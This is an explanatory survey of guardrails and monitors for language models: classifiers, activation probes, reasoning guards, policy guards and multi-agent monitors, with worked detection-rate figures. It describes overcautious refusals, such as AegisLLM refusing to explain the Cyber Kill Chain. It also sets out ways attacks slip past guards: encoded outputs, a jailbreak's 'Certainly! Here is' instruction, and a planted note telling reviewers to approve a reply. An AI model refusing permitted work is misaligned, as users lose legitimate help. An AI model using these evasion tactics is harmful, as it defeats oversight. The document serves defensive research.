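# Inference-time guardrails for language models: monitoring agents, optimised defence prompts and how to read their detection rates

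## What a guardrail is and how its errors are counted

A guardrail is software used with a language model to block, rewrite or steer harmful requests, replies and actions while the model is in use, without changing the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training). A company might use one to keep its customer-service chatbot from giving out instructions for a weapon, or to stop an assistant that can read and send email from forwarding a user's inbox to a stranger. The language model that the guardrail is applied to is called the target model.

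It helps to treat a deployed model as a function. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, writes it as

*r* = *f*(*s*, *u*)

where *u* is the user's message, *s* is the system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer, which users normally do not see) and *r* is the reply. The weights are inside *f*, and *f* is frozen. A guardrail changes what goes into *f* or what happens to its output. A few designs also read or nudge the signals inside *f* as it runs, still without altering a weight.

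A harmful request may be blunt, or it may be an attack such as a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A jailbreak is a request written to get a model to produce what it is meant to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to divert it from its user's task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that this works because language models take in everything as text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. They call these hidden injections "indirect" and also count "direct" injections, in which the user's own message overrides the system prompt.

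### Where a guardrail can act

The earliest point at which a guard can act is the request *u*, which it reads before the target model does and blocks if it looks harmful. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which describes a filter against privacy attacks, gives saving computation as a main reason to check here, since the target model doesn't generate a reply to a blocked attack. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that for models that search or browse, search results and stored memory are also worth checking.

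A guardrail can also be a defence prompt, which the deployer adds to the target model's input to tell the model itself what to refuse. Abdulkadir tried one snippet that instructed Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, not to go along with role-play that simulates an unsafe system. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a guardrail. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) classifies system prompts as "model-level" defences, alongside safety training, and *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts guardrails with prompt-based methods. But if the test is whether the weights change, a defence prompt belongs with the filters, because adding or removing one leaves *f* unchanged.

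Checking the reply is slower than checking the request, because the model has to write the reply first. However, a jailbreak has to end in harmful output, no matter how well it is disguised, and the harm may be plainer in the answer than in the question. Mazeika and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues, note that output filters can also be evaded, because a jailbroken model can write its answer in an encoded form that the filter fails to recognise.

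The last place for a guard is just before an action. An agent is a model that calls tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line, so its output may be an instruction to another program, and the damage happens when that program runs. A guard can check the call before letting it through. Ordinary text moderation is poorly suited to this. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on a computer. A moderation model's verdict on it will depend on the surrounding text, but the command is dangerous because nobody can undo the deletion.

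Some detectors read the target model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processes a prompt or writes a reply. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate stage, "intra-processing", although the guardrail still ends up acting on a request or a reply. These detectors differ in practice because they typically need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not have.

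### Filtering and mitigation

Wang and colleagues describe filtering as a function that takes a prompt, a reply or an internal signal and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the system discards the reply and shows a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that".

Mitigation changes the exchange but lets it continue. The guardrail may paraphrase a request so that an attack that depends on exact wording fails, steer the model while it writes, replace a harmful answer with a safe and still useful one, or remove parts of an answer. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests an output filter, ACI-Sentinel, that keeps only the passages of an agent's answer that are directly relevant to the user's question, in their original wording and order. This should remove material added by an injection.

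The same detector can serve either purpose. *PGuard* (2026) presents a detector that gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a risk score and lets the deployer choose whether to report, interrupt or steer. The choice affects how errors are counted. A filter's errors are easy to count because it either flags an item or does not. Mitigation may produce no flag, so someone has to read the final reply and judge whether it was harmful and whether it was still useful.

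### What "without retraining" means

Papers often advertise that their guardrails need no retraining. This means only that the target model's weights stay fixed. Other parts of the system may have been trained extensively, so it is worth checking which ones were.

The simplest guardrails need no training. The deployer writes a defence prompt or a list of forbidden patterns, or prompts an off-the-shelf language model to check the replies. A prompt optimised by software also belongs in this category, as long as the result is ordinary text.

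The guard has often been trained for its task even though the target model is left unchanged. Llama Guard and its successors, for example, are small open language models fine-tuned to classify requests and replies by type of hazard. Abdulkadir's system puts such a classifier behind a frozen Mistral model. Training the classifier required labelled examples and computing time, but it reads only text, so it can protect a model whose internals only the provider can see.

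An add-on is a small set of trained parameters that plugs into the target model and reads or shifts its internal signals. Examples include PGuard's detector and learned vectors that a deployer puts in front of the input in place of words. The original weights don't change, so removing the add-on restores the original model. But an add-on has to fit a particular model, and whoever runs it needs access to that model's internals.

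### Why deployers add guardrails to trained models

Most commercial models already refuse many harmful requests because of safety training, which changes their weights. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and the model learns from the ratings. In adversarial training, developers write attacks and train the model to resist them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, treats these methods as one layer and deployment guardrails as the next, since a second layer may catch what the first lets through. A second layer is useful because, by developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, attackers with ten tries could still carry out a prompt injection about half the time. When both layers are present, a jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange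 and the target model produces the harmful content.

A guardrail is also the only layer many deployers can adjust. The usual obstacles, according to Abdulkadir, are that the model comes as a managed service or that internal governance and infrastructure rule out changes to the weights. Adding a guardrail also takes fewer resources than retraining a large model, which requires data, hardware and a new round of testing. Guardrails do add delay and use memory on every request, but the classifier in Abdulkadir's experiment added roughly a tenth of a second to replies that took about seven to nine seconds to generate.

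Policies also differ between products and change over time. A chat companion for children, for example, needs stricter limits than a general assistant (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*). *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that checks each agent's output against an allowlist of expected behaviour and a blocklist of prohibited behaviour, including breaches of the organisation's own policies. When a policy changes, editing these lists takes much less work than retraining the model.

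### The basic rates

Suppose 1,000 requests reach a guard and 100 of them are harmful. The guard flags 90 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All requests | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all items that it flags: 135 out of 1,000, or 13.5%. Each has a different denominator, and a flag rate alone cannot tell a good guard from a bad one, since a guard that flagged 135 harmless requests and no harmful ones would score 13.5% too. (Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, depends heavily on how common harm is in the traffic.)

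Most guards do not produce a bare yes or no. They produce a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and flag everything at or above a cut-off, the threshold. Say the guard above used a threshold of 0.5. With invented figures for two other settings, the same guard on the same requests might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flag rate |
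|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 135 | 97% | 15% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 9 | 70% | 1% | 7.9% |

The guard is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. A lower threshold catches more harm but also bothers more innocent users, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. The effect of changing the threshold is easy to get backwards. Abdulkadir's filter has a "strict" mode that blocks at 0.8 and above and a "mild" mode that blocks at 0.5 and above, so "mild" blocks more.

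Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the effect on a real system by putting Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer sets, in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tested it with 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words. The main experiment used a blocking threshold of 0.50. They also calculated the results for a threshold of 0.90 with no check on the replies.

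| Input gate | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Blocks at 0.90 | 47 of 720 (6.5%) | 4 of 250 (1.6%) |
| Blocks at 0.50 | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |

With the gate at 0.90, the model answered 480 fewer harmful prompts and made one extra refusal. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 stopped another 30 harmful prompts but added 23 refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the product is for and on the test prompts. Only three of those 30 came from AdvBench, a set of 520 fairly blatant requests to which Jev gave an average score of 0.98. The other 27 came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe questions that sound alike, and whose 200 unsafe prompts had an average score of 0.87. Testing on AdvBench alone would have suggested that the threshold hardly mattered.

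These figures describe the guard and target model together, so they differ from the guard's own rates. At 0.50, Jev blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, a detection rate of 96.9%. The target model refused five of the 22 that Jev missed, which leaves the 17 in the table. Jev also blocked 24 of the 250 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 9.6%. The target model refused three more, so the system's false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the system refuses, is 10.8%.

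The matching figure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful reply or action. A model, a rule or a person has to decide which replies were harmful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a list of 14 refusal phrases and counted a reply as an answer if it was not empty and contained none of them. One of them read the replies to 40 harmful prompts counted as answered in the run without a gate and found that six were safe, so the 73.2% probably overstates how often the bare model gave harmful replies. The rule also erred the other way, counting a benign answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

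### Benchmarks

Researchers usually measure these rates on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing systems. Six benchmarks matter most for the designs that follow.

- HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to harassment, and measures how often attacks bring them about.
- StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden prompts and a grader that scores how specific and convincing a reply is, so that an attacker gets no credit for a model that complies with nonsense.
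- PHTest, by An and colleagues, tests for false refusals with 3,260 prompts that sound harmful, of which they labelled 2,069 harmless and 1,191 controversial.
- WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks; a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge, though Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) warn that a high score does not prove it dangerous.
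- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and can show whether a defence has damaged a model's general knowledge.
- AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, gives an agent 97 realistic tasks with tools such as email and online banking, and its first version had 629 security tests that pair a user's task with an attacker's goal.

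## Classifiers that screen requests and replies

According to *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), classifiers are the most widely used guardrails because they are simple and work well. They differ mainly in how much of the conversation they read and how much computing they do before answering.

### How a guard model produces a score

Llama Guard is a language model that generates its verdict as text. Its prompt contains a list of hazard categories, the conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's request or the assistant's reply. The output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" output also names the category.

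A language model writes each token by first assigning a probability to every token it could write next. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token of the answer can therefore serve as the guard's score:

score = *P*("unsafe" | categories, conversation)

The number is available as soon as the guard has read the text, before it has written anything.

Because the categories are part of the prompt, a deployer can replace them without retraining the guard. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports a test of this on OpenAI's content moderation dataset. With the dataset's categories in its prompt and no examples, Llama Guard scored 0.847 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's moderation service. It scored 0.945 on its own test set but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot that was absent from Llama Guard's training data. OpenAI's service scored 0.588 on ToxicChat.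 A guard's score on its developer's test set is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on other data.

A guard can classify requests and replies without generating text. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) built a guard called LeanGuard by training an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers. Three small classifiers use those numbers to judge whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complies and whether the reply is harmful. LeanGuard has 395 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3.

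Some guards have a third label for borderline cases. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the deployer has to decide whether to treat controversial items as safe or unsafe. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares both choices using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. Counting controversial requests as unsafe raised the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from 0.84 to 0.93 on HarmBench but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.68 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a stricter setting carries little risk of false alarms there.

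A guard can also misread a language that it officially supports. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) note that 媳婦 usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 prompts from Taiwan, which raised its F1 on local prompts by 0.289. The fine-tuned model's false positive rate was 3.7 percentage points lower than that of the strongest competing guard, a 95% reduction.

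### Reading the request, the reply or both

An input classifier reads only the request, so it has to predict how the target model will respond. If asked about a toxic chemical, the target model might give safety advice, give instructions for making the chemical, or refuse.

An output classifier reads only the reply, and some replies are hard to interpret without the request. For example, "About two hours, with the lid on" could answer a question about making soup or about making something harmful.

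The obvious remedy is to use both an input classifier and an output classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop Claude models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They replayed a sample of prompts from a programme that offered invited testers cash to break the system, and counted an attack as successful if the reply had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. About 14% of attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model with no classifier. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. However, this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed at those settings.

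An exchange classifier reads the request and the reply together, which separate request and reply classifiers do not. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first checks the request alone. It then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the target model writes it, each time along with the request and the rest of the conversation. The researchers used their existing input classifier for this without any special training.

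The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, because a larger model read the replies. But human testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. The classifier still has no information about what the user asks in other conversations or does with the answers.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in plain language. Some rules describe restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. Others describe permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and are included to limit needless refusals. Language models write example requests and replies for each rule, then translate, rephrase and disguise them to add variety. The classifiers train on these examples and on ordinary harmless text. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

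**Checking during generation.** People expect to read a chatbot's answer as it appears, so a guard that waits for the full reply causes a noticeable delay. In the 2025 system, the output classifier estimated after every token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. The system stopped the reply as soon as the estimate passed the threshold, but it could not take back words already on the screen.

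The version that Sharma and colleagues built for everyday use refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, while the target model alone refused 14%. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Cunningham and colleagues kept the checks during generation and set out to reduce the computation they require.

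Most traffic is plainly harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. In a two-stage cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues first built one in which the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic.

Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. But the first stage must miss few attacks, since the second checks only what the first flags. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks.

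This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though much of the reduction came from a newer, more efficient large classifier, which alone cut compute threefold. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the small first-stage classifier uses about 0.33 units on every exchange, and the large one adds an average of 0.1 because it checks only a tenth of them. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, so the next step was to find a replacement for it that used less compute.

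**Probes.** The target model's activations, which it computes anyway as it writes, already contain a good deal of information about what the text means. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no extra computation. At token *t*, the probe computes

*z*(*t*) = *W*ᵀ*ψ*(*t*) + *b*

*p*(*t*) = σ(*z*(*t*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*(*t*)))

Here *ψ*(*t*) is the list of activations from all layers at that token, *W* is the list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. The sum *z*(*t*), called a logit, can be any number. The function σ turns it into a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and a logit of 0 becomes 0.5.

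For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

**Averaging.** A reply of 1,000 tokens gives the probe 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and one alarm is enough to stop the reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens, with *M* = 16:

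*z̄*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − *M* + 1)] / *M*

Suppose 15 tokens in the window have a logit of −4 and one, perhaps the name of a poison in a history lesson, has a logit of 6. That token alone would get a harm probability of 99.8%, but the average of the 16 logits is about −3.4, which gives 3%, so the reply continues. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 2, the probability would be 88%. The probe thus responds to a run of suspicious tokens, while a single high logit usually has little effect. The deployed system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

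**Training on whole-reply labels.** Each training example has one label for the entire exchange, but a harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to rate those sentences as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error in proportion to e^(*z̄*(*t*)), so a token with an averaged logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The harmless opening of a harmful reply therefore has little effect on training, while in a harmless reply the tokens that the probe wrongly scores as most harmful get the most correction.

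The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the system. When every guard was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public chatbot collection, the probe let through fewer attacks than the small classifier and almost as few as the large one. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a reason not to let it refuse anything on its own.

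**The production system.** In the final design, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines both logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses the target model's internal state, while the classifier uses the text.

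Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe passed about 5,500 on to the next stage and the system flagged about 50 (0.05%). Cunningham and colleagues compare it with their earlier designs as follows, with the compute used by the input-and-output pair set to 100.

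| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's clear gain is in compute. It uses about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the pair. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but that earlier figure was an increase over the unguarded model and amounted to about 19 conversations out of 5,000. Their own rebuilt version of the pair refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

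Tests by Ant Group provide some outside evidence for the training method. Ant Group trained several probes on the same data and target model, changing only how the training weighted the tokens. The average F1 on harmful replies was 0.854 with equal weights, 0.865 with Anthropic's weighting and 0.873 with Ant Group's own variant, compared with 0.860 for the best separate guard model. Ant Group also tested how well the probes located the point where a reply turned harmful, by measuring how often an unsafe token scored higher than a safe one. The rate was 92.3% with equal weights and about 94.8% with both weighted methods, compared with 89.9% for the best separate guard model. These probes were slightly more complex than Anthropic's linear one, but they added less than 0.5% to the computation needed to run the model. Ant Group has released versions for 29 open models.

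### Should a guard reason before it answers?

While Anthropic was reducing the compute its guards needed, other developers were building reasoning guards, which write out an argument, known as a chain of thought, before giving a verdict. This technique helps language models with mathematics, but it makes a guard generate hundreds of tokens when one would be enough for a verdict.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained two guards from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One gives only the label, while the other reasons first and was trained on explanations written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning raised the F1 score only from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard safety benchmarks, but from 0.845 to 0.878 on two tests with custom policies.

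Nearly all of that larger gain came from CoSA, one of the two tests. Its policies can contradict what the guard learned in training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. On CoSA, the reasoning guard scored 0.882 and the label-only guard scored 0.818, no better than the same Llama model before its training as a guard. On the other test, the two guards' scores differed by only 0.005.

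The reasoning guard took 170.7% longer per item, or about 0.05 seconds instead of 0.02 on the researchers' hardware. Sreedhar and colleagues then trained a version to reason in a single sentence, which cut the extra time to 34.9%. It matched the full version on standard benchmarks but lost most of the gain on custom policies, where its F1 was 0.854. Adding training conversations about which topics a chatbot may discuss raised that to 0.876, about the same as full reasoning achieved without the extra data. Better training examples may therefore provide much of the benefit with less delay.

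They also trained a guard on examples with and without reasoning, so that a deployer could turn reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it scored 0.847 on the standard benchmarks, slightly above the guard that always reasoned. Training on reasoning therefore seems to help even when the guard doesn't produce any in use.

Na ran a stricter comparison in June 2026 and found no gain from training on written reasoning. Both guards started from the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same 127,465 examples, but one guard's copy had the written reasoning removed. Averaged over three training runs, the reasoning guard had an F1 of 81.35 out of 100 and the label-only guard 81.42. LeanGuard, which was smaller and took about 100 times less compute to run, reached 82.90.

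The reasoning seemed to have little influence on the verdict and mostly to justify an answer the guard had already reached. When Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for the same item and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of items. A probe on the guard's activations gave about the same harm probability, 0.67, near the start of the reasoning as at the end.

These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that reasoning adds little or nothing on standard benchmarks, where the categories are fixed and most decisions take a single step. Na did not test custom policies, where Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning helped most. Na also expects reasoning to help when rules combine or a decision takes several steps.

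The training method matters too. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, found that guards with ordinary reasoning and standard training did worse than guards without reasoning in all nine comparisons on harmful requests. They attribute this to standard training giving every token equal weight, so that the final label, "safe" or "unsafe", counts for little among hundreds of words of reasoning. Their guard, ARBITER, generates an argument that a request is safe, then an argument that it is unsafe, and compares the two. It is also trained with much more weight on the final label. ARBITER beat the guard without reasoning in eight of the nine comparisons. However, Islam and colleagues did not test the new weighting on a guard without reasoning, so some or all of the gain may come from the weighting.

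Reasoning can also make a guard's score less useful for setting a threshold. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and Na's reasoning guard only 10.1%. After a guard has reasoned to a verdict, the probability of the verdict token tends to be close to 0 or 1. Its confident mistakes then score as high as its correct detections, and no threshold can separate them. The two guards also differed in architecture, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a deployer who needs very few false alarms should check how many harmful items a reasoning guard catches at a similarly strict threshold, and not rely on its F1.

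### Guards that read a written policy

Llama Guard accepts new categories in its prompt, but many organisations have policies that are pages long, with definitions and exceptions. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models to apply such policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The deployer supplies a policy and the content to check, and can change what the guard blocks by editing the policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a label, and the deployer can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

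OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model received several policies at once and had to label a text correctly under every one. The larger safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, up from 32.5% before its training as a guard, and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, a much more capable general model, scored 43.2%. Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI guard, scored highest, at 52.2%.

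The written reasoning can help a moderator understand why the guard flagged something, but it is not a reliable record. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including statements that do not match the policy the deployer supplied.

Longer policies are much harder for guards to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies and tests whether guards can list every rule that the conversation broke. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter, for a total of about 29. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms that the policy itself defines, so a guard can't rely on prior knowledge of safety.

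| Share of cases with every broken rule correctly listed | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

This is a harsh way to score a guard. If its errors were independent, a guard that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time would get the full list right in about 37% of cases. A guard that only has to block or allow a conversation needs to find just one broken rule. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels, which came from a majority vote of language models. Human experts agreed with that vote a little over 90% of the time on the cases they reviewed. But none of this explains why gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when the rules interacted.

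Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the whole policy. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-safeguard-120b about one rule at a time and supplied each rule's relevant exceptions and conditions, its score on the second type of policy rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A deployer could do the same, but would have to organise the policy in advance and run the guard about 29 times per conversation. Splitting up the policy was only a partial fix, since the score with invented terms reached only 8.0%.

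Results on the same benchmark support Na's guess about where reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings and scored it on a more lenient measure that allows a few errors. Extra reasoning made little difference with independent rules, but it raised the score by 5.5 percentage points for rules with exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 for rules with invented terms.

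A trained classifier may still be the better choice when the policy is stable and labelled data is plentiful. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle or poorly documented risks where a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner reviews. It sometimes lets a conversation continue during the review and intervenes if Safety Reasoner finds a problem.

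## Monitoring agents that judge replies together

A monitoring agent is a general-purpose language model that a deployer has prompted to check a target model's inputs, outputs or actions. "Agent" is a loose term here, because a monitoring agent has a set role but doesn't need to call any tools.

A trained classifier such as Llama Guard learned to recognise harm from labelled examples, whereas a monitoring agent relies on its model's existing training and a written instruction. A deployer can therefore change the agent's task by editing a prompt. The agent is slower, because it usually writes out some reasoning before its verdict. The verdict also tends to be a word such as "safe", without a score, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust.

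Adding agents is easy because each new role requires only a new prompt, and several research groups have built guardrails in which two or more agents share the work.

### How AegisLLM handles a request

*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among an orchestrator, a responder, an evaluator and a deflector. The paper illustrates this division with a user who asks for good ways to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident.

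1. The orchestrator reads the request, finds nothing restricted in it and passes it on.
2. The responder, which is the target model, writes an answer. It describes the Cyber Kill Chain, a framework that divides a cyberattack into stages.
3. The evaluator checks the answer and marks it unsafe, because it sets out how an attack proceeds.
4. The request returns to the orchestrator along with the evaluator's verdict. This time the orchestrator marks it unsafe.
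5. The deflector sends the user a refusal.

If the evaluator had approved the answer, the user would have received it. If the orchestrator had flagged the request at the start, the deflector would have refused it and the responder would not have run.

Only the orchestrator and the evaluator are monitoring agents. In the experiments, the deflector was a few lines of code that returned a stock refusal or, for multiple-choice questions, a random letter.

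Whether this refusal is right depends on the deployer's policy. Security courses teach the Cyber Kill Chain to people who defend networks, so in most products this refusal would be a mistake. It makes sense only for a deployer who wants to suppress knowledge about cyberattacks in general.

The two monitors can have different defaults. Cai and colleagues suggest telling the orchestrator to treat a request as safe unless it is clearly harmful, and telling the evaluator to treat a reply as unsafe unless it meets set criteria. A borderline request then gets a reply, which the evaluator judges. The paper says the evaluator reads both the request and the reply, but the printed code for the jailbreak experiments passes it only the reply.

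### How AutoDefense handles a reply

In *AutoDefense*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) check only replies. Their system is old for the field, but they ran the same task with one, two and three agents on nine models, so the study is a good test of whether extra agents help.

AutoDefense puts the target model's reply into a template with OpenAI's content policy. It then analyses the intention behind the reply, infers what the user probably asked, and judges whether the reply is acceptable. In the three-agent version, each step has its own agent, and a coordinator calls on them in turn. In the two-agent version, one agent does the first two steps and another does the third. In the one-agent version, a single agent does all three steps from one prompt. If the verdict is "invalid", the system replaces the reply with a refusal.

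In one case from the paper, a user asked which stocks to buy for maximum returns, a question the test set counts as harmful. The target model, GPT-3.5, named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Tesla. The intention analyser described the reply as investment advice with no warning about risk. The prompt analyser inferred that the user had asked for stocks with high potential. The judge then rejected the reply as financial advice from an unlicensed source.

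Zeng and colleagues withheld the user's prompt from all of these agents because a jailbreak that works on the target model might also work on the monitors. Their main attack included instructions never to use words such as "cannot" and "unable", and to begin the answer with "Certainly! Here is". A monitor given those instructions might follow them. The reply normally contains the harmful material without the jailbreak instructions, so the prompt analyser can reconstruct a plain version of the request. They expected a plain harmful request to trigger the safety training of the model behind the agents.

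Hiding the prompt also removes context. In the same experiments, 29.44% of attacks succeeded when Llama Guard read only the reply, and 21.28% when it also read the request. Hiding the prompt does not fully isolate the monitors either, since an attacker has some control over what the target model writes. A jailbreak could ask the model to end its reply with a note telling any reviewer to approve the answer.

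### The argument for several agents

The case for dividing the work depends on the task having separable parts, on a model doing one part more reliably than all of them at once, and on separate checks failing independently.

It is fairly plausible that the task can be divided, since what a reply is for, what question it answers and whether a policy allows it are different questions, and an agent can write down an answer to each. AegisLLM divides the task by which text is available, with one check before the answer is generated and one after. The parts can still overlap. In the stocks case, the intention analyser had already done much of the judge's task by listing "red flags" and recommending a qualified adviser.

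Splitting the work between agents is meant to make monitoring more reliable when the model follows long instructions badly, since such a model may skip steps if one prompt contains three tasks. When a single agent handled the stocks reply, it wrote a few lines of reasoning and approved it. A coordinator that asks for each step separately makes skipping harder. If this is the main benefit, weaker models should gain the most.

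Suppose that each monitor flags 80% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones, and that the monitors' errors are statistically independent. The system's overall detection and false-positive rates then depend on how it combines their verdicts.

| Rule for blocking | Harmful items blocked | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two monitors flags it | 96% | 9.8% |
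| Both of two monitors flag it | 64% | 0.3% |
| At least two of three monitors flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |

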